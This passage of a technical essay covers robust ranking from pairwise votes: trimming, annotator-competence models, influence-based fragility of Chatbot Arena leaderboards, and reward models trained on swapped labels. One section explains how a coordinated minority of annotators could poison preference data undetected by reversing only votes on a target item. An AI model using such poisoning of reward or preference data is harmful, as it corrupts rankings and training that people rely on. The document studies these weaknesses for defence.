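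On the Hawkins, Bradu and Kass data, the same penalty could not flag all ten outliers because they lay far out in predictor space. A comparison cannot lie that far out, since its predictors are always 1 for one item, −1 for the other and 0 for the rest. It can still have high leverage if one of its items has few other votes.

In theory, the method finds all the bad votes and flags no good ones under three conditions. The scores must not be able to fit the errors, the errors must be large compared with ordinary noise, and the pattern the bad votes leave in the residuals must not be too similar to that of a good vote. If the last condition fails, the method wrongly flags at least one good vote more than half the time.

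Huber-LASSO becomes slow on large datasets because every vote adds an unknown. The same paper therefore offers a faster algorithm, linearized Bregman iteration, which builds up the error terms in small steps and stops early. The researchers used it to reconstruct an image from 346,737 comparisons of nearby pixels, a tenth of which they had corrupted. The mean squared error was 0.17%, compared with 1.66% for least squares.

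### Iterative trimming

*Fast Adaptive Algorithm for Robust Evaluation of Quality of Experience* (Xu, Yan and Yao, 2014) uses least trimmed squares. If the number of bad votes is known, the algorithm follows the usual procedure of alternately refitting the model and reselecting the votes that fit it best. It is fast because it starts from a single fit to all the votes instead of many random starts, but a badly distorted first fit could lead to a poor result.

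Since the number of bad votes is rarely known, they also designed an adaptive version.

1. Fit all the votes and count those that contradict the fitted order.
2. Set aside 75% of that number, starting with the largest residuals.
3. Refit to the remaining votes and count the contradictions among all the votes again.
4. Increase the number set aside by 3%, but never beyond the current count.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until the number set aside equals the count.

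At the end, the algorithm has set aside as many votes as contradict its ranking. It makes no allowance for honest dissent.

### Tests with known flips

To measure precision and recall, the three researchers simulated votes on 16 items. They drew a random true order, generated votes that followed it perfectly and then reversed a random share of them. They gave Huber-LASSO the exact number of reversed votes, so its precision and recall are equal. The adaptive algorithm estimated that number. The table gives averages over 100 runs.

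| Votes | Share reversed | Adaptive trimming, precision | Adaptive trimming, recall | Huber-LASSO, both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10% | 0.993 | 0.994 | 0.962 |
| 1,000 | 30% | 0.942 | 0.943 | 0.905 |
| 1,000 | 40% | 0.825 | 0.805 | 0.805 |
| 1,000 | 45% | 0.670 | 0.653 | 0.698 |
| 5,000 | 10% | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| 5,000 | 30% | 0.998 | 0.998 | 0.972 |
| 5,000 | 40% | 0.959 | 0.962 | 0.917 |
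| 5,000 | 45% | 0.847 | 0.842 | 0.837 |

When half the votes are reversed, both methods do about as well as guessing, and no method can do better. If fewer are reversed, extra votes help a great deal because they make the true order clearer.

These conditions are favourable because even the smaller simulation has about eight votes per pair, so a simple majority vote on each pair would expose most of the flips. The honest votes also never conflict, whereas real voters disagree, particularly about items of similar quality. The adaptive algorithm would treat every honest vote that contradicts its ranking as an outlier.

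For 100 runs with 1,000 votes, 15% of them reversed, adaptive trimming took 3.65 seconds and Huber-LASSO took 690, about 190 times as long. The gap was much smaller in *Exploring Outliers in Crowdsourced Ranking for QoE* (Xu, Yan and colleagues, 2017), where adaptive trimming took 3.1 seconds and Huber-LASSO took 22.5 in the same comparison. Trimming with a known number of bad votes took 0.3 seconds.

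### What the methods flag in real votes

Adaptive trimming flagged 716 of the 3,840 votes (18.65%) on one of the ten videos. It flagged 173 of 1,655 votes (10.45%) on a set of still images, where the votes were fewer and less evenly spread. Nobody knows which of these votes were careless, so neither percentage measures the method's accuracy.

The vote counts for the video suggest that many of the flagged votes were honest. The 716 flagged votes are exactly those that contradict the final ranking. Voters split 17 to 15 between versions 3 and 4, and adaptive trimming flagged the 15 minority votes. Huber-LASSO, set to flag about as many votes overall, ranked the two versions in the opposite order and flagged the 17 majority votes.

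The counts also contain a loop of majorities. Of the 32 people who compared each pair, 21 preferred version 7 to version 10, 29 preferred 10 to 11, and 18 preferred 11 to 7. The final ranking puts 10 above 7 and 7 above 11, so the method flags the first and third majorities. It overrules them because of how the three versions fared against the other 13. Those results may give a good overall ranking, but they are weak evidence that the 21 people who preferred 7 to 10 made a mistake.

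Xu and colleagues checked one such case. Seven people had preferred the first of two distorted images of fruit and four had preferred the second, but after the researchers removed the most suspect 5% of votes, the second image ranked higher. They then asked 20 more people to judge the pair carefully in a laboratory, and 80% chose the second. One image was blurred and the other had blocky artefacts in the background, so people's choices depended on whether they looked at the foreground or the whole picture. The new ranking matched the laboratory majority, but the seven who preferred the first image may simply have used a different criterion.

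Their tennis data show the same limitation more clearly. Among 4,074 matches, the eight most suspect results were all correctly recorded upsets in which the lower-ranked player won, including Nikolay Davydenko's win over Rafael Nadal.

### A vote that lies on no loop

Suppose item E has been compared only once, by a voter who preferred it to A. Least squares sets E's score 1 above A's, so the residual is zero. If the vote is reversed, E's score becomes 1 below A's and the residual is still zero. The vote has a leverage of 1, the highest possible value, and no method that works from the residuals can detect an error in it. A second vote on the same pair could reveal a conflict but not which vote was wrong.

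A theorem in the 2017 paper by Xu and colleagues makes this requirement precise for a method closely related to iterative trimming. If there are $K$ bad votes, the joint leverage of any $3K$ votes must be below one half. With ten items and one vote per pair, this leverage is 0.4 for $K=1$, so the theorem guarantees detection of a single sufficiently large error. For $K=2$ it reaches 0.7, and the guarantee no longer holds. In the simulations, trimming often works well beyond this limit, but a single vote that is on no loop is enough to violate the condition.

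A connected set of $n$ items with $m$ votes has $m-n+1$ independent loops. One video in the main dataset has 3,840 − 16 + 1 = 3,825 loops. Language-model datasets often have a single label on a single pair for each prompt, which gives 1 − 2 + 1 = 0 loops. Ranking more responses creates loops but does not necessarily help. When one contractor ranks nine responses, the ranking produces 36 pairs and 28 independent loops, but the pairs can never contradict one another because they all come from the same ranking.

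Detection then depends on how the reward model generalizes across prompts. The model scores responses using features that many prompts share, so a label that favours a rude answer can look surprising if hundreds of other labels favour polite ones. This works only if people judge those features similarly across prompts. A network flexible enough to memorize every label leaves almost no residual to reveal a bad one, much as if each pair had its own free scores.

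### Trusting, ignoring or inverting an annotator

A label that nobody has repeated can still be checked against the same person's other labels. Shejole, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Finding the Signal in the Spam*, give each worker $k$ a competence $\beta_k$ between −1 and 1 and set the chance that this worker prefers $i$ to $j$ at

$$P(i\succ j\mid k)=\sigma\big(\beta_k(r_i-r_j)\big).$$

A competence of 1 gives the ordinary Bradley-Terry model, 0 describes someone who clicks at random, and −1 describes someone who systematically reverses the answer.

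The algorithm alternates between scores and competences. With the scores fixed, let $d$ be the score of the item a worker chose minus that of the item they rejected. The worker's new competence is

$$\beta_k=\frac{\sum d}{2\sum\kappa d^2},$$

where each $\kappa$ is a positive weight from the previous round, and the sums run over the worker's votes. The result is positive for a worker who mostly chooses higher-scoring items, near zero for random clicking and negative for reversed votes. The algorithm then updates the scores, using the competences to weight or invert each vote, and repeats both steps.

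Shejole and colleagues tested it on 250,249 votes from 4,091 workers about which of two faces looked older. The people's true ages were known, and the method ordered 79.2% of pairs correctly, against 79.0% for plain Bradley-Terry. There was little room for improvement because the dataset's creators had already removed workers who failed test questions with obvious answers. The researchers then added artificial workers who clicked at random, always chose the same side or reversed their answers, until they made up 44.4% of the workforce. The rankings from plain Bradley-Terry became substantially worse, while those from models that estimate workers' competence deteriorated least. In simulations without adversaries, however, estimating competence slightly reduced accuracy when there were few votes to estimate it from.

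*Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip* (Hosseini, Abdolali et al., 2026) uses the same formula to train a reward model for simulated robots. Each expert labels a separate set of pairs, so the experts can be compared only through the shared reward model. In one task, a robot had to sweep an object into a hole, and one of the four simulated experts reversed every preference. The method reached about 85% success, compared with near zero for a standard method that trusts all labels equally and 100% for training on the true reward.

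Consistently reversed labels can be more useful than random ones because they still carry information. In a walking task with 500 comparisons, two reliable experts and three random ones produced a score of 263. Replacing one of the random experts with an adversary raised the score to 533.

### When annotators coordinate

Reversing the sign of every score and every competence leaves all the probabilities unchanged, so it is impossible to tell from the labels alone which experts are honest. Hosseini and colleagues' method trusts the majority. Training starts with all rewards at zero and every expert equally trusted, so the larger group sets the initial direction, and later updates reinforce it. All 200 runs found the correct direction with three reliable experts and one adversary, but when there were three adversaries and one reliable expert, every run trusted the adversaries and inverted the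 honest expert's labels. Across every possible mix of ten experts, the method was right about 99% of the time when reliable experts outnumbered adversaries and did little better than chance when the numbers were equal.

A minority group can also succeed by being dishonest only some of the time. When the simulated adversary reversed its preferences only a quarter or half of the time, its estimated trust was near zero or slightly positive, so the method no longer inverted its labels. Suppose instead that each member of a group labels 95 of 100 pairs honestly and reverses the five that involve a particular target. A method that gives each annotator a single competence score would rank the members among the better annotators and give their false labels nearly full weight.

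Concentrating reversed votes on one item also defeats loop checks. In the simulations with 16 items, each item takes part in about an eighth of the votes. If a group controlled all the votes on the worst item and reversed them, that item would beat every other, and the votes would form a perfect order with no contradictions to find. Adaptive trimming recovered more than 99% of the flips when a similar share of votes was reversed at random, but it would find none of these. Test questions with known answers would not expose the group either, unless they involved the targeted item.

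## Two votes that decide first place on Chatbot Arena

Chatbot Arena is a public website that ranks language models by popular vote. A user enters a prompt, two models answer it, and the user picks the better answer or declares a tie. The Bradley-Terry model turns the votes into a score for each language model. In *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings*, Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025) found that deleting just two votes from a public release of 57,477 was enough to change which model ranked first.

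The researchers were looking for influential votes rather than wrong ones, and nobody had planted errors in the data. But their method relies on the influence function, a standard tool for finding outliers, and masking can cause it to miss groups of votes.

### How few votes it takes

The study covered seven sets of model comparisons and two sets of sports results. A language model judged some of the comparisons. The table gives the number of votes or games whose removal put a different competitor first.

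| Dataset | Judge | Removed | Total | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | people | 2 | 57,477 | 0.003% |
| NBA basketball | – | 17 | 109,892 | 0.015% |
| Chatbot Arena | language model | 9 | 49,938 | 0.018% |
| Vision Arena | people | 28 | 29,845 | 0.09% |
| Webdev Arena | people | 18 | 10,501 | 0.17% |
| Search Arena | people | 61 | 24,469 | 0.25% |
| MT-bench | language model | 40 | 2,400 | 1.7% |
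| ATP tennis | – | 6 | 278 | 2.2% |
| MT-bench | people | 92 | 3,355 | 2.7% |

MT-bench is a set of 80 questions meant to separate strong models from weak ones, and its human judges were mostly graduate students. Removing 92 of their votes moves first place from GPT-4 to Claude-v1. Huang, Shen and colleagues suggest that the expert judges and careful questions make this ranking sturdier, but that can't be the whole explanation. The MT-bench ranking is also fairly sturdy when a language model is the judge, and the NBA ranking is fragile even though the results of basketball games are hardly in doubt.

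The gap between the top scores matters more. When the researchers removed every vote involving the second-placed model on Chatbot Arena, the number of votes they had to delete to change the top-ranked model rose from 2 to 38. When they removed the models in second to fifth place, it rose to 63.

Random deletions are much less damaging. In 100 trials per dataset, removing 1% of the votes at random changed the leader only on the human-judged Chatbot Arena, where it did so in 23 trials. Randomly removing 0.1% of the Chatbot Arena votes, or about 57, still changed the leader in 3% of trials, because the leader was barely ahead.

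Chatbot Arena also publishes rankings that allow for chance. It refits the scores to many random resamples of the votes (the bootstrap) and places one model below another only if their confidence intervals do not overlap. Several models can therefore share first place, but removing 29 votes still changed which ones did. The intervals describe how much the scores would vary with another random sample of votes, not how far removing a few chosen votes can move them.

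### The two votes

Some passages in the study put OpenAI's GPT-4-0125-preview first before the two votes were deleted, and others put OpenAI's GPT-4-1106-preview first. The only consistent account is in the appendix that reproduces the prompts and answers, where GPT-4-0125-preview lost both votes. Deleting a model's losses can only help it, so GPT-4-0125-preview must have been second, and the deletions moved it past GPT-4-1106-preview.

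Its opponents were two much weaker models. Vicuna-13b was in 43rd place according to the main text, although another appendix lists it in 22nd, and StripedHyena-Nous-7B was in 45th.

The user in the first vote asked how to write Python classes that others could install with the tool pip. GPT-4 gave a full walkthrough with code, while Vicuna's shorter answer broke off mid-word. The user in the second vote was a computer science student who wanted challenging C++ projects for a CV. GPT-4 suggested a memory allocator, a compiler and eight other projects. StripedHyena suggested chatbots, recommendation systems and similar applications, many of which have no particular connection with C++.

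The researchers asked GPT-5.1, a later OpenAI model, how easily a user could tell the answers apart, on a scale where 5 meant one was clearly better. It rated the first pair 4.5 and the second 5, and favoured GPT-4's answer both times. This is some evidence that the voters made mistakes, especially in the first case. But both prompts showed GPT-4's answer first, and the order of answers can affect a language model's judgment. And a student who asked for "creative ideas" might have preferred the AI projects.

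### The influence of a single vote

To find such votes, the method estimates how much each one contributes to the gap between two scores. Let $s$ be the list of all the models' scores, with one fixed at zero because only differences matter. For vote $n$, let $x_n$ have a 1 for the first model, a −1 for the second and zeros elsewhere. Let $y_n$ be 1 if the first model won and 0 if it lost, and let $p_n=\sigma(x_n^{\mathsf T}s)$ be its fitted chance of winning. Give each vote a weight $w_n$, normally 1. At the best fit, the weighted residuals balance:

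$$\sum_n w_n\,(y_n-p_n)\,x_n=0.$$

If the weight of vote $n$ changes slightly, the scores must shift to restore the balance. Differentiating the equation gives the size of that shift:

$$\frac{\partial s}{\partial w_n}=H^{-1}x_n\,(y_n-p_n),\qquad H=\sum_m w_m\,p_m(1-p_m)\,x_m x_m^{\mathsf T}.$$

Now let $c$ have a 1 for the leader, a −1 for the runner-up and zeros elsewhere, so that $c^{\mathsf T}s$ is the gap between them. The influence of vote $n$ on that gap is

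$$\underbrace{c^{\mathsf T}H^{-1}x_n}_{\text{leverage-like term}}\times\underbrace{(y_n-p_n)}_{\text{residual}}.$$

Deleting a vote lowers its weight from 1 to 0, so the estimated change in the gap is the negative of this product. The study's printed formula has an extra factor of $p_n(1-p_n)$, which does not follow from the derivation and is probably a misprint.

The residual explains why losses to weak opponents rank so high. If other votes firmly determine the scores of all the runner-up's opponents, each vote's influence on the runner-up's score is its residual divided by the sum of $p(1-p)$ over all the runner-up's votes. A loss to an opponent that the runner-up had a 95% chance of beating has a residual of size 0.95, compared with 0.5 for a loss to an equal and 0.05 for a win over the same weak opponent.

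The leverage-like term depends on which models met and on how tightly other votes constrain their scores. If the weak opponent had faced only the runner-up, the term would be zero, because deleting the vote would change the opponent's score but not the gap between the top two models.

We can also use the formula to estimate how close the race must have been, using made-up but plausible numbers. If the runner-up had 1,000 votes and $p(1-p)$ averaged 0.2, the sum would be 200, and deleting one of these losses would raise the runner-up's score by 0.95/200, or about 0.005. Two deletions could change the leader only if the gap in scores were below about 0.01, in which case the leader would be expected to win only about 50.2% of direct comparisons.

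The number of deletions needed to overturn a given lead grows in proportion to the number of votes, so collecting more votes of the same kind would not change the percentage that must be deleted. That percentage does depend on how many models are competing. With six models, as in MT-bench, each takes part in about a third of the votes. In an arena with more than 40, a typical model takes part in less than 5%, so deleting a much smaller share of the total can change its score. The number of models therefore explains part of the difference between MT-bench and Chatbot Arena in the table.

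### From single votes to a set

Finding the worst set of votes by trial and error is infeasible because there are more than $10^{194}$ ways to choose 57 votes from 57,477. In 2020, Tamara Broderick, Ryan Giordano and Rachael Meager proposed a shortcut, the approximate maximum influence perturbation, which estimates the effect of deleting a set by adding up the influences of its members. They applied it to economics studies, including a trial of small loans with more than 16,500 households, where removing 15 produced a statistically significant result of the opposite sign.

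Huang, Shen and colleagues adapted the shortcut to rankings. They use the following procedure to test whether deleting a share $\alpha$ of $N$ votes can change the top $k$ models.

1. Fit the Bradley-Terry model to all the votes.
2. Take one model inside the top $k$ and one outside it, starting with the pair whose scores are closest.
3. Calculate every vote's influence on the gap between the two, including votes in which neither took part.
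4. Select the $\alpha N$ votes whose deletion should shrink the gap most, and add up their estimated effects.
5. Delete those votes, refit the model exactly and see whether the order has changed.
6. If it has, stop and report the votes. If not, go on to the next pair.

The whole check took less than three minutes on a laptop for about 50,000 votes. In all nine datasets, the votes that the method selected did change the leader after the refit.

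Deleting three votes changed the top five on Chatbot Arena, and deleting one changed the top ten. Every deleted vote involved at least one of the two models that changed places. Adding votes may work differently. The study cites earlier research in which a model's rank was changed by rigged votes that didn't involve that model.

### Why single influences do not add up

The ten comparisons between responses A and C show what the shortcut leaves out. C originally lost all ten, and two of those losses were flipped to wins. Without the two wins, C would have no finite score, so we add half a vote to each side. C then has 2.5 wins and 8.5 losses, and its score relative to A, the log-odds of winning, is $\ln(2.5/8.5)=-1.22$.

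Removing one flip lowers the score to $\ln(1.5/8.5)=-1.73$, a change of 0.51. Removing both lowers it to $\ln(0.5/8.5)=-2.83$, a change of 1.61, which is more than three times as large. When only one flip is removed, the other still raises C's score and masks much of the removed flip's effect.

| Method | One flip removed | Both flips removed |
|---|---|---|
| Influence function, added up | 0.40 | 0.80 |
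| Exact single deletions, added up | 0.51 | 1.02 |
| Delete one, refit, delete the next | 0.51 | 1.61 |
| Exact refit without the flips | 0.51 | 1.61 |

The influence function gives 0.40 because the slope of $\ln(\text{wins})$ at 2.5 wins is 1/2.5. It holds this slope constant as wins are removed, but the actual slope rises to 1/0.5, or 2, at 0.5 wins. Computing the exact effect of each single deletion corrects the first column but still underestimates the second.

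This can lead to a wrong conclusion. Suppose that many other votes fix the score of a response D at −2.3 relative to A, so that C ranks above D. Adding the influences gives C a predicted score of −2.02 without the flips, which would keep it ahead of D. Its actual score without them is −2.83, which puts it behind D. An analyst who refits only when the sum predicts a change in ranking would miss this one. Huang, Shen and colleagues' software has an option to refit in every case.

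Here the influence function at least picks the right two labels. In regression it can pick the wrong points as well. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Most Influential Subset Selection*, worked out why for least squares. Write $h$ for a point's leverage. The influence function underestimates the effect of deleting that point by a factor of $1-h$, so it is least accurate for the points with the greatest leverage. Groups are worse. If a dataset contains $c$ identical copies of a point, then

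$$\frac{\text{effect of deleting all } c \text{ copies}}{\text{effect of deleting one}}=\frac{c\,(1-h)}{1-c\,h},$$

which is always more than $c$ and has no upper limit as $h$ approaches $1/c$. For three copies with a leverage of 0.3 each, the ratio is 21. The ten outliers in the Hawkins, Bradu and Kass data are not identical, but they lie close together and have leverages of 0.06 to 0.09. Ten copies with a leverage of 0.08 would have 46 times the effect of one, which helps to explain why deleting any one of those outliers barely moved the plane.

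Hu and colleagues call this amplification. They also describe the opposite, cancellation, in which deleting two points has less effect than deleting one of them. Both depend on the cross-leverage $h_{ij}$, which measures how strongly the outcome at one point affects the fitted value at the other. If $A_i$ and $A_j$ are the exact effects of deleting each point alone, the effect of deleting both is

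$$\frac{(1-h_{ii})(1-h_{jj})(A_i+A_j)+h_{ij}\,q_{ij}}{(1-h_{ii})(1-h_{jj})-h_{ij}^2},$$

where $q_{ij}$ combines each point's position with the other's residual. The cross-leverage makes the denominator smaller, which amplifies the total. But $h_{ij}q_{ij}$ can have the opposite sign to $A_i+A_j$, and then the two effects partly cancel. When $h_{ij}$ is zero, the single effects add up exactly.

Removing one of the two Chatbot Arena votes barely changes the influence of the other, because both are about well-connected models that have a great many other votes. Adding up the influences of individual votes is least reliable for clusters of similar votes about a model with few other votes.

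### Deleting one point at a time

The obvious remedy is greedy deletion, which removes the most influential point, refits, and repeats, so each refit accounts for the points already removed. In the ten-label example, the first deletion changes C's score by 0.51 and the second by another 1.10, which add up to the correct total.

Huang, Burt and colleagues compared this greedy method with six alternatives in least-squares regression. Each method had to find a set of at most about 1% of the data whose removal would reverse the sign of a coefficient. Such a set existed in all six tests, three on simulated and three on real data. The table also gives running times on a larger simulated dataset with 75,000 points and 50 predictors.

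| Method | Tests passed | Running time |
|---|---|---|
| Influence functions, added up | 1 of 6 | 0.03 seconds |
| Exact single deletions, added up | 2 of 6 | 0.05 seconds |
| Greedy, with influence functions | 5 of 6 | 63 seconds |
| Greedy, with exact single deletions | 6 of 6 | 76 seconds |
| NetApprox | 5 of 6 | 60 minutes |
| FH-Gurobi | 1 of 6 | 4 minutes |
| FH-Gurobi with a warm start | 4 of 6 | over an hour with only 10 predictors |

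The last three methods use mathematical optimization designed for this kind of regression.

One simulated test had 1,000 points with a downward slope and a single point a million units away along both axes. That point alone turned the slope upward, but its residual was almost zero, so the influence function selected an ordinary point instead. Exact single deletion solved this test but failed the next, in which ten outliers formed a cluster. Removing all ten changed the slope from 0.52 to −0.99. Both additive methods selected a mixture of outliers and ordinary points, and removing those points left the slope positive. The greedy methods selected exactly the ten outliers.

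The same thing happened with real data. In records of 65,539 mouse brain cells, removing 172 cells reversed the association between two genes. Both greedy methods found such a set, while the additive methods failed to reverse the association even with 656 deletions. In a sample of 340 house sales, three houses determined whether larger pools were associated with higher or lower prices, and the additive methods missed that too.

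Greedy deletion has no general guarantee. Hu and colleagues proved that it finds the best pair in their cancellation setting if the most influential single point belongs to that pair. Otherwise, the first deletion is wrong and later steps cannot undo it. Amplification can cause this, because the most influential group of points may not include the most influential single point. Huang, Burt and colleagues could construct such failures but found none in realistic data.

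Results for least squares may not hold for votes, because the Bradley-Terry model is a logistic regression. But Hu and colleagues compared one-pass and greedy selection on a logistic regression and a small neural network, and the sets that greedy selection found were more influential on average at every size they tried. They had to average over five trained copies of the neural network because training has no unique result. Refitting after every deletion also takes much more computation for a network than for a regression. Huang, Shen and colleagues did not use greedy deletion on the arenas, since they only needed to show that small decisive sets exist.

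### Estimating the interaction instead

A correction for interactions might avoid the repeated refits. Heo, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution*, add one to the ordinary estimate. Let $f$ be the quantity of interest, such as the loss on held-out data, and let $\delta$ be the estimated shift in the model's parameters when a group leaves, still a sum of single shifts. They estimate the change in $f$ as

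$$\nabla f^{\mathsf T}\delta+\tfrac12\,\delta^{\mathsf T}H_f\,\delta,$$

where $H_f$ describes the curvature of $f$. The second term contains a contribution from every pair of examples in the group. They tested it by removing groups of similar examples and retraining, with six combinations of dataset and model. In all six, the new estimate ranked the groups' true effects more accurately than the ordinary one, and the rank correlation rose by as much as 0.67.

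This correction would not help with a leaderboard. A gap between two scores is linear in the parameters, so its curvature is zero and so is the new term. In the ten-label example, the estimate for C's score would remain 0.80. The estimate falls short because $\delta$ assumes that the parameters shift in proportion to the weight removed. Expanding the score to second order in the votes' weights, as Samyadeep Basu and two co-authors proposed in 2020, raises the estimate to 1.12. That is closer to 1.61, but Heo and colleagues found Basu's version unstable in their tests.

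The new interaction term can even make an estimate worse. Suppose we want to estimate how much removing both flips lowers the loss on a clean label in which C loses to A. The true reduction is 0.20. The ordinary estimate is 0.18, and adding the interaction term reduces it to 0.13, because the term corrects for the curvature of the loss but not for the underestimated shift in the score. One tiny example is weaker evidence than six experiments, but it involves flips that reinforce each other, which is the case that matters for masking.

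### What a refit proves

A change of leader found in this way is certain, because the approximation only chooses which votes to delete and the new ranking comes from an exact refit. Broderick, the study's senior author, said in MIT News' *Study: Platforms that rank the latest LLMs can be unreliable* that users don't need to trust the theory behind the approximation, because they can drop the listed votes and rerun the analysis.

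Failing to find a decisive set does not prove that none exists, because the approximation may underestimate the effect of the best set. Huang, Shen and colleagues name masking as the main reason for this, yet they describe MT-bench as robust to the removal of 1% of its votes. The smallest decisive set of human votes that their method found contains 92, but a smaller one might exist. Ruling that out would require a lower bound on the number of deletions. Researchers have developed algorithms that provide such a bound for linear regression, but the arena study does not apply any to rankings.

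### Influential votes and wrong votes

A vote's influence on the ranking depends only on which two models met and which one won, not on the prompt or the answers. If GPT-4-0125-preview lost to Vicuna-13b several times, all those losses have the same influence, whether the voter clicked the wrong button or had a good reason, so the method could have listed any of them. Refitting doesn't help tell them apart, since it uses the same information.

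The two losses may also be honest upsets. Deleting only such losses would exaggerate GPT-4's lead over its opponents, just as deleting B's honest wins over A widened the gap between their scores. Removing the two votes therefore doesn't make the ranking more trustworthy.

Some decisive votes are unsurprising. The single vote that determined the top ten was a win for Gemini Pro, in 10th place, over Mixtral-8x7B, in 11th. Similarly, 17 basketball games decide which NBA team ranks first, and no one suspects that the league recorded the wrong winners.

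Broderick told MIT News that many of the influential votes looked like user error, since the user chose the answer that seemed clearly worse. But she added that "we can never know what was in the user's mind". The voter might have clicked by mistake, paid little attention or been unable to decide. Huang, Shen and colleagues recommend asking voters how confident they are and having other people assess the answers, either of which would provide evidence about a vote that the scores cannot.

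Every dataset has a most influential set, so its existence is no cause for suspicion. *Testing Most Influential Sets* (2025) derives how much influence to expect from such a set under ordinary sampling variation, so analysts can test whether the observed influence is excessive. A set with excessive influence may still contain no errors. *Finding Most Influential Sets* (2026), whose search method handles millions of observations, lists possible causes of high influence that include contaminated records, duplicated records, and a result's dependence on one subgroup, whose votes may be sincere.

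Wrong votes can also have almost no influence on which model ranks first. A careless vote between two models near the bottom of the table barely affects the gap at the top, and flipped votes that favour the leader can offset those that favour the runner-up. A search for the votes that decide first place would therefore miss most wrong votes. To find bad labels in reward model data, influence functions need a different target that bad labels move in a consistent direction.

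## Reward models trained on swapped labels

Nobody planted errors in the arena votes, so we can't use them to measure how much damage bad labels do or how many a screen would catch. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) planted errors in Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless dataset (HH), a public collection of human preferences between an AI assistant's answers. Wu swapped the preferred and rejected responses in a random 0, 10, 20, 30 or 50% of the 160,800 training pairs, and trained a separate reward model at each level for one epoch, a single pass through the data. The 8,552 test pairs kept their original labels.

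Wu trained DeBERTa-v3-base (86 million parameters) five times at each rate, with different random seeds, and Gemma-2-2B (about 2 billion parameters) three times.

### Accuracy and margins

Accuracy is the share of test pairs in which the model scores the preferred response higher. DeBERTa's accuracy fell by 0.9 percentage points with 10% of the labels swapped, 2.5 points with 20% and 4.5 points with 30%. At 50%, where the labels carry no information, it fell by 17.4 points, to chance.

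The average margin on the test pairs shrank much sooner. Wu fitted an S-shaped curve to the margin and estimated that it halved at a swap rate of 16.3% for DeBERTa and 32.6% for Gemma. Wu tested no rate between 30% and 50%, so the Gemma estimate depends heavily on the shape of the curve.

Many individual predictions changed even though accuracy changed little. DeBERTa trained with 10% of the labels swapped ordered 11.3% of the test pairs differently from the model trained on unswapped labels. About 6% of the pairs went from right to wrong and about 5% from wrong to right, so the net change in accuracy was small.

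Longer responses also gained an advantage at first. The ordinary correlation between a response's length and its score rose from 0.16 with no swaps to 0.29 with 30% of labels swapped, then fell to 0.15 at 50%. Wu also reports 0.39 at 50%, but that is a rank correlation.

To test the effect in use, Wu had the reward models choose the best of up to 64 answers to each of 200 prompts, then scored the choices with a judge model trained on unswapped labels. Choosing with a clean reward model raised the judge's score by 0.335, but choosing with a model trained with half the labels swapped did not raise it, although that model's own scores for its choices kept rising as the number of candidates grew.

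*Towards Data-Centric RLHF* (Shen, Sharma and Qin, 2024) reports an earlier experiment on four preference datasets, with models of up to 7 billion parameters. With 30% of the labels flipped, the models kept between 79% and 95% of their peak accuracy. These percentages understate the damage because guessing already gets half the pairs right. A model that falls from 70% to 55% keeps 79% of its accuracy but loses three quarters of its advantage over guessing.

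Reinforcement learning can suffer at lower error rates. In *B-Pref*, Lee, Smith and colleagues (2021) trained simulated robots on preferences from artificial annotators that made mistakes 10% of the time, and the robots often performed poorly. In *Similarity as Reward Alignment*, Rajaram, Cotton and Sinz (2025) found that on similar tasks, some existing methods lost up to 73% of their performance on particular datasets at error rates of 20% or less.

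### Why the majority survives random flips

Suppose that a share $p$ of careful annotators would prefer response A to response B, and that every label has the same chance $e$ of a flip. A recorded label favours A if the annotator chose A and no flip occurred, or if the annotator chose B and a flip did occur. The probability of a label for A is therefore

$$p(1-e)+(1-p)e=(1-2e)\,p+e.$$

Subtracting one half leaves $(1-2e)(p-\tfrac12)$. Random flips thus multiply A's lead over an even split by $1-2e$. This factor is positive as long as $e$ is below one half, so the majority stays on the same side.

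With $p=0.9$ and $e=0.2$, the recorded share is 0.74. A Bradley-Terry model that fits the labels perfectly sets the difference between the two scores equal to the log-odds of this share, so the difference falls from $\ln(0.9/0.1)=2.20$ to $\ln(0.74/0.26)=1.05$. Accuracy does not change, because it depends only on the sign of the difference, which is still positive.

In practice accuracy falls somewhat, because a smaller lead is harder to detect in a finite dataset. For close calls, the number of labels needed to find the majority grows in proportion to $1/(1-2e)^2$, where $e$ is the flip rate. Compared with unflipped labels, this is about 2.8 times as many labels at a flip rate of 20%, 6.25 times at 30% and 25 times at 40%. Accuracy can therefore change little at low flip rates and then drop quickly as the rate nears 50%.

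The formula also predicts that a margin should halve at a flip rate of 18.75% for $p=0.9$, at a lower rate for more lopsided preferences, and at 25% for near-ties. DeBERTa's 16.3% fits this pattern, but Gemma's 32.6% is above the 25% maximum. Wu suggests that larger models may tolerate more corruption. Another possibility is that after a single epoch, a network's scores may not have reached the best fit that the formula assumes.

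### What a loss-based screen sees

Reversing a label changes its margin from $m$ to $-m$. The two losses differ by exactly $m$, so a smaller margin brings clean and flipped labels closer in loss. In the example, a label for A originally has a loss of 0.11 and a label for B a loss of 2.30. With flipped labels in the training data, the losses are 0.30 and 1.35. The standardized residual of a label for B falls from 3.0 to 1.69, which is below the usual cutoff of 2.5.

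Lowering the cutoff would catch most of the flips but also flag honest dissent. Of the 100 labels in the example, 26 favour B: 18 are flips, and eight come from people who preferred B. Two more flips turned votes for B into votes for A, so they look normal. The table repeats the calculation for other pairs, assuming a flip rate of 20%, a perfectly fitted model and a screen that flags every label that disagrees with the majority.

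| True share preferring A | Recorded share | Score difference without flips | Score difference with flips | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 79% | 4.60 | 1.35 | 96% | 99% |
| 90% | 74% | 2.20 | 1.05 | 69% | 90% |
| 75% | 65% | 1.10 | 0.62 | 43% | 75% |
| 60% | 56% | 0.41 | 0.24 | 27% | 60% |

When opinion is nearly even, most of the flagged labels are honest.

In *Two Minds Better Than One*, Zhang, Jing and colleagues (2025) measured how well such a screen works on real text. They flipped 40% of the labels, trained a reward model and flagged the 40% of pairs with the highest loss. Of the flagged pairs, 78% had flipped labels, compared with 40% in a random selection. Since they flagged as many pairs as they had flipped, recall was also about 78%. Loss can therefore be a useful signal even when flips are common, as long as the flips are random and the network has not memorized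 them.

### When the network memorizes its labels

Once a large network has memorized every training label, including the flipped ones, further training increases every margin, as it does with separable data. At a margin of 5, the loss is 0.007 whether the label is correct or flipped.

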